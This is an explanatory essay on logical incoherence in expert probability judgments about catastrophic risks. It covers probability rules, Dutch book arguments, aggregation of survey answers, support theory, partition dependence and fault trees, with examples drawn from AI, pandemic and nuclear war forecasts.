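# Logical incoherence in expert probability judgments about catastrophic risks

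## When probabilities about catastrophes contradict each other

Catastrophic risk assessment tries to quantify the risk of rare and very destructive events, such as a reactor accident, a nuclear war, a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people, or human extinction. Few such events have occurred, and human extinction never has, so analysts rely heavily on expert judgment. They usually ask specialists for several probabilities at once, such as how likely extinction is this century, how likely a lesser catastrophe is, how much of the risk comes from each cause, and how much of it falls before 2050.

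Suppose an expert puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, the chance that humanity survives to 2100 at 96%, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of all people by 2100 at 5%. Even a reader who knows nothing about the risks themselves can find two errors here. Extinction and survival cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but these add up to 102%. Extinction would also kill at least a tenth of all people, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe of that size. The expert could fix both errors by lowering the chance of extinction to 4%, or by raising the chance of the catastrophe to 6% and lowering the chance of survival to 94%, but we can't tell from the numbers alone which correction is right.

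A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, and incoherent otherwise. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) formally defines a list of probabilities as coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes reproduces every number on the list. To illustrate, you could list each way the century could go, in as much detail as the questions need, and spread 100 points over those futures. The answers are coherent if some spread matches all of them at once, and no spread does so for the expert above.

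### The rules

The rules for consistent probabilities follow from three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out. A probability lies between 0 and 1. A statement that must be true has probability 1. If two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The rule for complements comes straight out of these:

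P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

The expert's 6% for extinction and 96% for survival break it by two points.

For causes that exclude one another, the total is the sum:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

An expert who gives 4% to extinction mainly from AI, 3% to extinction mainly from anything else, and 5% to extinction overall contradicts themselves, because the first two should add up to the third but come to 7%. Psychologists call this pattern, where the whole gets a lower probability than the sum of its parts, subadditivity.

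Real causes often overlap, though, and then the sum counts some futures twice. A century can contain both a nuclear war and a terrible pandemic. The general formula subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If two possible causes of a catastrophe each have a 10% chance, a coherent probability for "at least one of them" can be anywhere from 10% (they always occur together) to 20% (they never do), and is 19% if they are independent. So an analyst who adds up the probabilities of overlapping causes and compares the sum with the total may find a contradiction that isn't there. Intuition can lead to the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky points out in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that extinction could happen in many ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events happens. In Yudkowsky's example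 of seven events at 10% each, the chance of at least one is about 52% if they are independent.

Nested events have a simpler rule. If A can't happen without B happening too, then

P(A) ≤ P(B)

which is what the 6% for extinction and 5% for the wider catastrophe violate. Time horizons are a case of the same thing, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. An expert can't give 3% to extinction by 2050 and 2% to extinction by 2100. That expert may well believe that the danger will pass and that the second half of the century will be far safer than the first. The risk per year can fall almost to nothing. The accumulated risk can only stay level or rise.

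Conjunctions, where two things both happen, have a ceiling and a floor:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

with zero as the floor if the left side is negative. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, illustrate both limits with two statements at 0.6 each. A probability of 0.7 for the pair is too high, and 0.1 is too low. Going over the ceiling is a conjunction error. An expert commits one by giving 5% to "AI escapes human control" and 7% to "AI escapes human control and humanity dies out as a result".

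The floor seldom matters for disasters, whose probabilities are small, but it matters for safeguards. Yudkowsky warns about reassurances that rest on a long list of safeguards when the failure of any one would be enough for disaster. If there are five safeguards and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is between 75% and 95%. Anyone who accepts those figures and still claims 99% safety is incoherent.

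The last rule needs conditional probability. P(X|W) stands for the probability of X given that W happens. The law of total probability is

P(X) = P(X|W) × P(W) + P(X|not W) × P(not W)

The overall probability is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it has to lie between them. Suppose an expert thinks a global catastrophe has a 30% chance if a war between great powers breaks out and a 2% chance if it doesn't. An overall answer of 1% would contradict those estimates, however unlikely the expert thinks war is. If the expert gives war a 10% chance, the overall answer should be 4.8%.

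Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when a scientist calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is a conditional probability, the chance of disaster given that the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all sound. Their test case is the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. In an invented example, a calculation puts the risk at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the risk, which makes the overall risk about eleven times the calculated one. The 1-in-10,000 figure is a guess, and nobody has a good way to pin it down. But an expert who accepts both that figure and the 1% chance of a flaw, and still quotes 1 in 10 million as the overall risk, has broken the law of total probability.

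### The Dutch book argument

The classic argument against breaking these rules, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, treats probabilities as betting prices. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance should consider $20 a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair according to that person's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss.

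Suppose an expert gives a 20% probability that the next disaster to kill ten million people will be a pandemic before 2050, 15% that it will be a war before 2050, and only 25% that it will be either one before 2050. A bookmaker sells the expert a ticket that pays $100 if the pandemic happens for $20, and a matching ticket on the war for $15. The bookmaker then buys a ticket from the expert for $25 that pays $100 if either one happens. The expert has paid $35 and received $25.

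| What happens | Expert collects on the two separate tickets | Expert pays on the combined ticket | Net result, with the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| War | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

By the Dutch book theorem, if a set of betting prices violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss for one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved a converse in 1955. Roughly, no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices satisfy the axioms.

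The argument is weak as a practical warning. The expert can refuse to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Reversing every bet in the table would also guarantee the incoherent expert a $10 win, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. Losses of this kind also seem to be rare. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for people who had lost money to others through a related fault, circular preferences. They found 107 articles but no demonstrated case. Bets on extinction have the further problem that nobody would be left to settle them.

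The two separate tickets together pay exactly what the combined ticket pays in every possible future. The expert has valued the same thing at both $35 and $25, and so doesn't have a single opinion about how likely that payout is. There is also a proof, which doesn't involve bets, that some coherent set of forecasts would score better than the incoherent set however events turn out.

### Whose contradiction is it?

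The rules of probability apply to one person's answers at one time. Most published figures on catastrophic risk summarize many people's answers, so these figures can contradict each other even if no one person's answers do.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some questions asked for the probability that AI would be able to do a given task within 10, 20 or 50 years. In 196 cases, a participant gave lower probabilities for longer periods. This is individual incoherence, because anything AI can do within 10 years also counts as something it can do within 20. The survey team deleted these answers as errors. However, seven of the 196 gave answers to such questions that added up to 100%, which suggests that they treated the periods as non-overlapping and divided their probability among them. If so, they misread the question, but their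 probabilities were coherent.

The same survey also contains an inconsistency of the other kind, group inconsistency. The median answer was 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and 10% for the chance that this happens through human inability to control advanced AI. The second event is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But no respondent saw both questions, so the medians don't show that any individual was incoherent. The gap probably isn't just chance in who got which question, because the means also differ (16.2% against 19.4%), by more than two and a half standard errors on the published figures. More likely, the wording of the second question brought a specific danger to mind. That would be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded.

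Some pairs of probabilities look contradictory only because the questions look alike. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Both this figure and the AI researchers' 5% could be described as the probability of an "AI catastrophe", but the 5% is for a far worse event, so the nesting rule leads us to expect it to be lower.

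A question's detailed conditions can also stop one event from being a subset of another. Extinction is included in "a tenth of humanity dies" on most readings. But if the catastrophe question requires the deaths to occur within five years, a slow extinction through falling births would count as extinction and not as a catastrophe.

Rounding can make coherent probabilities look contradictory. An expert who believes the risk is 0.4% from one cause, 0.4% from another and 0.8% from the two combined will write 0, 0 and 1 in whole percentages. Rounding can also inflate the sum. An expert who puts ten causes at 0.1% each, but is reluctant to write zero on a form that takes only whole numbers, will enter 1 for each, so the causes add up to 10% instead of 1%. With ordinary rounding to the nearest percentage point, the stated total for *n* exclusive causes can differ from the sum of their stated probabilities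 by as much as (*n* + 1)/2 points even if the expert is coherent, so a gap of five points across ten causes does not prove incoherence.

An answer of exactly zero causes more trouble, because most people who write it mean "too small to bother with", but the rules of probability apply to it as an exact figure. If extinction by 2100 has probability zero, then so does extinction by then from any single cause, by any earlier date, or following any development the expert thinks possible. If an expert writes 0% for extinction, 5% for a nuclear war and 2% for extinction if that war comes, the last two answers imply an overall risk of at least 0.1%, which contradicts the first. A literal zero also makes no allowance for the possibility, raised by Ord and colleagues, that the reasoning behind the number is mistaken.

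### Why medians can mislead

Group inconsistency can arise even when everyone answers every question and nobody makes a mistake. Here are three experts, each of them perfectly coherent, on two causes of catastrophe that exclude one another:

| | Cause A | Cause B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 10% |
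| Mean | 4% | 4% | 8% |

The median total is six points higher than the sum of the medians for the two causes because the medians come from different experts. The median for each cause comes from Expert 3, who gives the lowest total. The median total comes from one of the other two experts, who agree about the size of the danger but disagree about where it comes from. None of the experts added incorrectly or included risk from a third cause.

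The means do add up, and this is no accident. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, compare averaging with majority voting. Let three people judge two claims and their conjunction. The first accepts both claims, the second only the first claim, the third only the second claim. A majority then accepts each claim, and a majority rejects the two together. Write "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, and the averages come to 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent. (The medians of those ones and zeros simply reproduce the majority's muddle.)

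Dietrich and List also restate an older theorem about methods that calculate a group's probability for each event from the members' probabilities for that event alone, and assign zero whenever all the members do. Outside trivial cases, the only such methods that always produce coherent group probabilities from coherent members are weighted averages that use the same weights for every event. Taking the median can therefore produce incoherent probabilities, and so can another popular method, averaging the logarithms of the odds. In an example from the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the latter method combines answers of 50%, 25% and 25% into about 32.5%. If exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others, all three events get about 32.5% and the total falls short of 100%.

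Analysts still have a decent reason to use medians. Answers about catastrophes are very lopsided, and a few people at 80% or 90% can pull the mean far from what most of the group thinks. In the survey of AI researchers, the mean for the first extinction question was about three times the median. Also, the means of coherent answers are guaranteed to be coherent only if the same people answer every question. If Expert 3 skips the last column of the table, the mean total becomes 10% while the causes still add up to 8%. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* treats this situation, in which coherent judges each answer only some of the questions, as a separate problem. An analyst needs each person's full set of answers to find out whether anyone has contradicted themselves.

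### Coherent and still wrong

Coherence is how well a person's probabilities fit each other, and accuracy is how well they fit the world. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called these two standards coherence and correspondence, and Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, traces them to two philosophical theories of truth. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, illustrate the difference with two faulty rulers. A metre rule that is really 99 cm long gives the same wrong measurement every time, while an elastic one gives a different measurement every time and so can't be relied on to give the right one.

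In a grimmer example from Arkes and colleagues, someone believes there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. These probabilities are coherent, but a similar belief in Thabo Mbeki's South African government led to some 330,000 deaths, by one estimate, because the government failed to roll out treatment in time. It would be far better to believe that HIV causes AIDS with probability 99.9% and that it doesn't with probability 1%, even though these probabilities are incoherent because they add up to more than 100%.

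It is an open question how often coherent judgments are also accurate. For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) interviewed 133 men at an economics conference, nearly all of them economists, about prostate cancer and the blood test for it. They checked whether each man's estimates of the chance of cancer given a positive test, and of a positive test given cancer, were consistent with each other under probability theory. The men whose estimates were consistent were no closer to the published cancer rates than the rest, and if anything slightly further off. The interview was short and covered a single medical topic, and the sample was large enough to detect a moderate link but could have missed a weak one. Wright and colleagues describe two earlier studies of their own that found no link between coherence and calibration, meaning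 how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. However, in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate.

When two probabilities contradict each other, the contradiction alone establishes a minimum amount of error, without any outside evidence. If someone gives 6% to extinction and 96% to survival, the numbers add up to 102%, so their combined error is at least two percentage points. It could be as much as fifty. A pair that adds up to 100% could be exactly right, but it could also be far off.

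Checking probabilities for coherence would be a minor tool in most forecasting, where forecasts can be scored against outcomes. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and Wright and colleagues cite that steady feedback as one reason for their good record. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many questions, with lower scores better. It is nearly useless for extinction. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 on the question and one who said 10% will score 0.01. Both scores look excellent, they come decades too late, and a single outcome can't show which forecaster estimated the risk better.

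Forecasts can be checked for coherence the same day they are made. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) applies such checks to AI systems for this reason. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the mistake is clear before anyone votes. Wright and colleagues write that when events lie in the far future and there is nothing to validate the judgments against, ensuring that the judgments are coherent is the only strategy left. They also found only a few studies of whether experts, as opposed to students, are coherent.

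Checking whether probabilities are coherent does not detect partition dependence. An expert who divides 100% among the causes listed on a form gives a coherent set of probabilities, but might have given a different, equally coherent set if the form had listed other causes.

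## Fault trees: how dividing an event changes its probability

An expert who divides a risk among listed causes depends on whoever drew up the list. In engineering, the list is often a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into the ways it could happen. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces one for radioactive waste buried in a salt mine. A meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcanic eruption could release the waste directly. Groundwater could also carry it out, for example after a fault opens in the rock or someone accidentally drills into the mine. Analysts estimate a probability for each branch and combine them using the rules of probability. Even if the arithmetic is careful, the result depends on which branches someone chose to draw.

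In 1978 the same three psychologists tested whether people notice when branches are missing, using the familiar example of a car that won't start. Some participants divided 100 starting failures among the seven branches of a full tree: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems". Others did the same with a pruned tree, which had only three of the named branches plus "all other problems".

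With the full tree, college students put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief combined. A pruned tree left out those three branches, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

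| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The probability mechanics assigned to the "other" branch rose by about 40% of the amount it should have, compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. But only 29 mechanics took part, and even they left more than half of the missing failures unaccounted for.

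Every participant's answers had to add up to 100, so the conflict is between groups of people who saw different trees. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely. For a reactor or a dam, the overall probability of failure usually matters most.

Designers of real systems have missed branches too. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. An analyst who treats the five systems as independent has no branch for that fire. A garage could check its fault tree against its repair records, but nobody has a comparable record of core meltdowns. The committee that reviewed the US government's 1975 study of reactor accidents was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could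 not say by how much.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A brings to mind a certain strength of evidence, called its support and written s(A). When someone judges whether A or B is true, and exactly one of them must be, the probability they give to A is its share of the support:

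P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If the person then judges B against A, B gets the remaining share, so the two answers add up to 100%.

When there are more than two possibilities, a person judging the probability of one of them, A, weighs it against all the others lumped together as "not A". The theory assumes that the others have less total support when lumped together than when considered separately. Suppose a disaster has exactly four possible causes, only one of which can occur, and each has one unit of support. The three alternatives to any one cause should then have three units in total. If lumping them together halves that to 1.5, each cause is given a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%. With only two causes, there is nothing to lump together, so each gets 50% and the total is 100%.

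This account suggests a remedy called unpacking, which replaces a general description of an event with a list of specific ways it could happen. Brenner and Koehler (1999) argue in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that unpacking raises the judged probability because a list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and can give more weight to those they already had in mind.

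In the original version of the theory, the support for an unpacked description equalled the sum of the supports for its parts. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this in 1997. If A covers exactly the same ground as A₁ and A₂, which exclude one another, the revised rule is

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

As the left-hand inequality predicts, people give a lower probability, relative to accidental death, to "homicide" than to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Under the right-hand inequality, the number can rise again if people judge the two kinds of homicide separately and someone adds up the answers. A risk analyst can therefore inflate a total twice, first by listing the causes in the question and then by asking about them one at a time.

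Evidence can also increase the excess, even when it favours no cause over another. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky gave people a murder story with five suspects. The probabilities of guilt had a higher sum when the story contained more evidence against every suspect. Brenner and Koehler explain this with an election. Someone judging a strong incumbent's chances tends to think about reasons the incumbent might win or lose, and pays little attention to each challenger's case. Someone judging a long shot is more likely to consider the rivals one by one. The stronger a possibility looks, the more support its rivals lose from being considered as a group. By the same logic, a briefing that makes every cause of a catastrophe more convincing could raise the sum of the experts' probabilities, although only one cause can be the main one.

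The theory has exceptions. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual examples can lower its judged probability. People may give a lower probability for death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than for death from disease, apparently because the listed diseases are weak examples and draw attention away from heart disease and cancer. An analyst who unpacks "global catastrophe" into a few exotic scenarios might therefore get a lower estimate.

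### Doctors and the diagnoses nobody named

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested support theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who make probability judgments for a living. The doctors read a short case describing a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half used a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

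Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split into three added diagnoses and a smaller "none of the above", a total of 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Appendicitis is the textbook cause of pain in that part of the body, so probably few of the doctors had forgotten it. Seeing it on the list seems to have led them to give it more weight.

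Forgetting is an even less likely explanation for the results of a second experiment. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and randomly assigned each doctor to judge the probability of one of four outcomes. On average, the doctors gave 14% to death in hospital, 26% to death after discharge but within a year, 55% to survival for between one and ten years, and 69% to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

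Each doctor in the experiment gave only one number, so no individual doctor was inconsistent. But random assignment makes the inconsistency between groups stronger evidence than most. If all the doctors had held coherent beliefs and the question had not affected their answers, the four averages should have added up to about 100%, apart from chance differences between the groups. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the total ran from 134% to 194%. The doctors also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome they were given was likely.

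The researchers tested whether people overestimate the probability of any outcome they are asked about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students and asked half for the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Support theory predicts this pattern, in which the probabilities of four outcomes add up to more than 100% but those of two outcomes do not. Brenner and Koehler note that in some other experiments, the probabilities of two complementary outcomes did not add up to 100%.

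Individual doctors contradict themselves too. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making*, 84 residents and trained physicians each estimated the probability of every diagnosis on a list for a single patient. A single doctor's estimates usually added up to well over 100%, although the diagnoses were supposed to be mutually exclusive. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which professional restaurant managers also broke the addition rule when they judged why restaurants fail.

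Unpacking sometimes changes people's decisions as well as their estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a CT scan of the head. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. But the effect on decisions is less dependable than the effect on estimates. In a travel experiment in *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on whether they would switch from the plane to the train.

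### An equal share for every category

Support theory explains why people judge a category more probable when someone names its parts. A simpler habit might explain much of the same effect. When a form has *n* boxes, people may start by giving each box a probability of 1/*n* and then adjust too little for what they know.

Craig Fox and Rottenstreich proposed in 2003 that the wording of a question pulls people's answers toward equal probabilities for each possibility it suggests. They found that people gave higher probabilities when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week than when asked whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest or it isn't) and pulls answers toward 1/2, while the second suggests seven and pulls them toward 1/7.

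The result is called partition dependence. A partition is a division of the possible outcomes into categories that do not overlap and together cover every outcome. Fox and Robert Clemen showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that partition dependence affects the methods professional analysts use to question experts. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but it was still present among leading specialists in decision analysis, whose job includes designing such questions.

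A simple model makes the size of the problem easier to see. Let P be the probability a person actually believes, and let λ (lambda) be the weight that belief gets in the answer. The rest of the weight goes to the equal split:

Answer = λ × P + (1 − λ) × 1/*n*

Suppose an expert is sure that a global catastrophe will happen and is asked what its main cause will be. The expert believes there is a 50% chance that it will be a pandemic, 30% that it will be nuclear war and 20% that it will be something else. Let λ be 0.7. One form lists three causes: pandemic, nuclear war and anything else. Another lists eight by splitting "anything else" into AI, climate change, a supervolcano, an asteroid, nanotechnology and a smaller "anything else".

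| Main cause | Belief | Answer with 3 causes | Answer with 8 causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 50% | 45% | 38.75% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 31% | 24.75% |
| Everything else combined | 20% | 24% | 36.5% |

The equal split gives each entry 10 points on the short form and 3.75 on the long form. "Everything else" has six entries on the long form, so it gets a total of 22.5 points from the split. Nuclear war went from well ahead of "everything else" to well behind it, although the expert learned nothing between the two forms. Both columns of answers add up to 100%.

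The error is proportionally largest for very unlikely causes. If an expert believes that an asteroid has a 0.01% chance of being the main cause, the expert in the model assigns it about 3.8% on the long form, which is nearly 400 times too high. A real expert would probably know enough about asteroids to avoid most of that error. Experts have less knowledge to counteract the equal split when hazards have no track record, as with many entries on long lists of AI harms.

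People lean towards an equal split even when they have data. In experiments by Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006), participants watched a series of coloured shapes and then judged how likely each colour or shape was. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an equal split over the categories. The bias was generally weaker among participants who felt more confident about what they had learned.

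The equal split can explain the Stanford doctors' answers on the fault trees, but it can't fully explain the students' answers about cars. For the doctors, moving from three entries to six raises the equal share of "none of the above" and its parts from 1/3 to 4/6, so a weight of 57% on the equal split would produce the 19-point rise. For the students, four of the seven entries on the full tree became one of four entries on the pruned tree, so the equal share fell from 4/7 to 1/4, a drop of 32 points. That is the largest drop the model allows, and it occurs only if people ignore their beliefs completely. The students' answers dropped by 33 points with one pruned tree and 38 with the other, although their answers on the full tree were far from equal. Many of them probably also failed to think of the missing branches.

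### Noise in recall

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argued in 2014 that much of this pattern needs no special rule about descriptions or boxes. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, which is a perfectly sensible method, but they miscount each case with some probability *d*. The average estimate is then

Average estimate of P(A) = (1 − 2*d*) × P(A) + *d*

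Random errors push low probabilities up and high ones down, because when an event almost never happens, there are many chances to count it by mistake and few to miss it. For an event and its opposite, the two distortions cancel, and the average estimates add up to 100%. For *n* mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, they add up to 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*, where *d* is the error rate. With four possibilities and a 10% error rate, the total is 120%. Random errors alone therefore reproduce the central pattern of support theory.

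Even slight noise matters for rare disasters. Suppose an expert's underlying beliefs put the total risk of a catastrophe at 4%, spread over eight mutually exclusive causes, and *d* is only 1%. On average, the expert will estimate the total risk at about 4.9%, but the separate estimates for the eight causes will add up to about 11.9%. The sum is higher because each extra question adds almost a percentage point of error, even if the expert hasn't forgotten any causes or been swayed by a vivid description.

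Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2020) explained the same formula differently. They suggest that people imagine a small number of cases and then deliberately make the resulting estimate less extreme, because a small sample can mislead. Someone who imagines five possible futures, none of which contains a catastrophe, would be wrong to conclude that the probability is zero. One standard statistical correction adds one imaginary case with a catastrophe and one without, which gives one in seven, or about 14%. On this view, people accept some incoherence in return for estimates that are more accurate on average.

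To tell noise apart from other explanations, Costello and Watts looked for combinations of answers in which noise should cancel out. One comes from rearranging the formula for overlapping events:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Noise adds *d* to the sum twice and subtracts it twice, so the sum should still average zero even if all four estimates are off. In two experiments, the sum averaged close to zero, while other combinations in which noise should not cancel deviated in the expected direction. Support theory gives no particular reason to expect this cancellation.

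The homicide example counts against noise as a complete explanation. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same cases, so random miscounting should affect both equally. Noise can explain the difference only if the longer description also changes which cases come to mind, and that explanation requires something like support theory's account of memory.

The doctors' answers about the heart attack patient also suggest that the excess came partly from noise and partly from neglecting the outcomes nobody had named. In the noise model, no average estimate can fall below *d*. The doctors gave an average of 14% to death in hospital, so *d* could be at most 14%, and the estimates for four outcomes could add up to at most 128%. They added up to 164%, and even the bottom of the confidence interval was 134%. The test is rough, because only about 13 doctors judged each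 outcome and the error rate may differ between questions.

The two noise accounts, Costello and Watts's model and the sampling model, make different predictions for conditional probabilities. In two experiments, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater found that the sampling model fitted people's average answers better.

### Attempts to remove the effect

In their 1978 work, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tried the obvious remedy of warning people that the list may be incomplete. Directing participants' attention to what the tree had left out only partly helped.

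Asking for a range instead of a single number may not prevent partition dependence. Someone who doesn't know how to divide up a risk could give a range wide enough to include the answers other forms would have produced. But in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants' lower and upper bounds still depended on the partition.

Analysts can also break a complicated event into simple pieces, ask for a probability for each piece and calculate the event's probability from the answers. This guarantees that the calculated probability agrees with the pieces. But when Wright and colleagues compared calculated forecasts with forecasts people made directly for the same events, they found no gain in calibration. They warn that if the pieces share a bias, combining them will magnify it. An expert who overestimates each of eight rare causes by one percentage point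 will overestimate the calculated total by eight.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. That should prevent the worst mismatches, such as one vivid diagnosis set against "anything else", but it doesn't settle how finely to divide the list. People will still give different answers when shown eight equally detailed causes of catastrophe than when shown twenty, and there is no correct number of causes to list. An analyst who uses several partitions can at least see how much the answers depend on the choice.

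Clemen and Canan Ulu proposed a more direct correction in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008). Their model, like the one above, treats a stated probability as a mix of the person's support for the event and an equal split among the possibilities. When someone judges a single event against its opposite, there are always two possibilities, so the equal split adds the same amount to every answer, and subtracting one answer from another removes it.

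With λ again at 0.7, the expert who believes in a 50% chance of a pandemic, 30% of nuclear war and 20% of anything else says 36% when asked only about nuclear war and 71% when asked about "a pandemic or nuclear war". Subtracting the first answer from the second removes the effect of the equal split and leaves 35% for a pandemic. This is below the 50% the expert believes because belief had only 70% of the weight. The same method gives 21% for nuclear war and 14% for anything else. The three results add up to 70%, and dividing each by 0.7 gives back 50%, 30% and 20%.

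The subtraction would work just as well if noise produced the constant, since the two formulas have the same form for a single event and its opposite. Clemen and Ulu reported preliminary experimental evidence that their method reduces partition dependence. The method takes more questions than a simple list, and random error can easily hide small differences between large answers, which is a serious drawback when the causes of interest have probabilities of 1% or less. It also requires the pull toward an equal split to be the same for every question, but that pull is weaker on subjects the expert knows well.

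## Nuclear war: crises, scenarios and expert forecasts

Fault trees list the parts of a risk, but people who think about nuclear war usually tell a story in which one event leads to the next, such as troops crossing a border, talks collapsing and someone firing first. Each added event makes the story less probable, because more has to happen, but often makes it more convincing.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. Poland was under martial law at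 the time, so an invasion wasn't hard to imagine.

The forecasters chose from nine categories that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Their average estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The same forecasters answered a pair of questions about oil, and 245 Canadian students answered a pair about floods. All the averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few high answers.

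| Outcome | Who answered | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet break (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: dramatic price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America (cause: Californian earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway. A break in relations doesn't bring Poland to mind in the same way.

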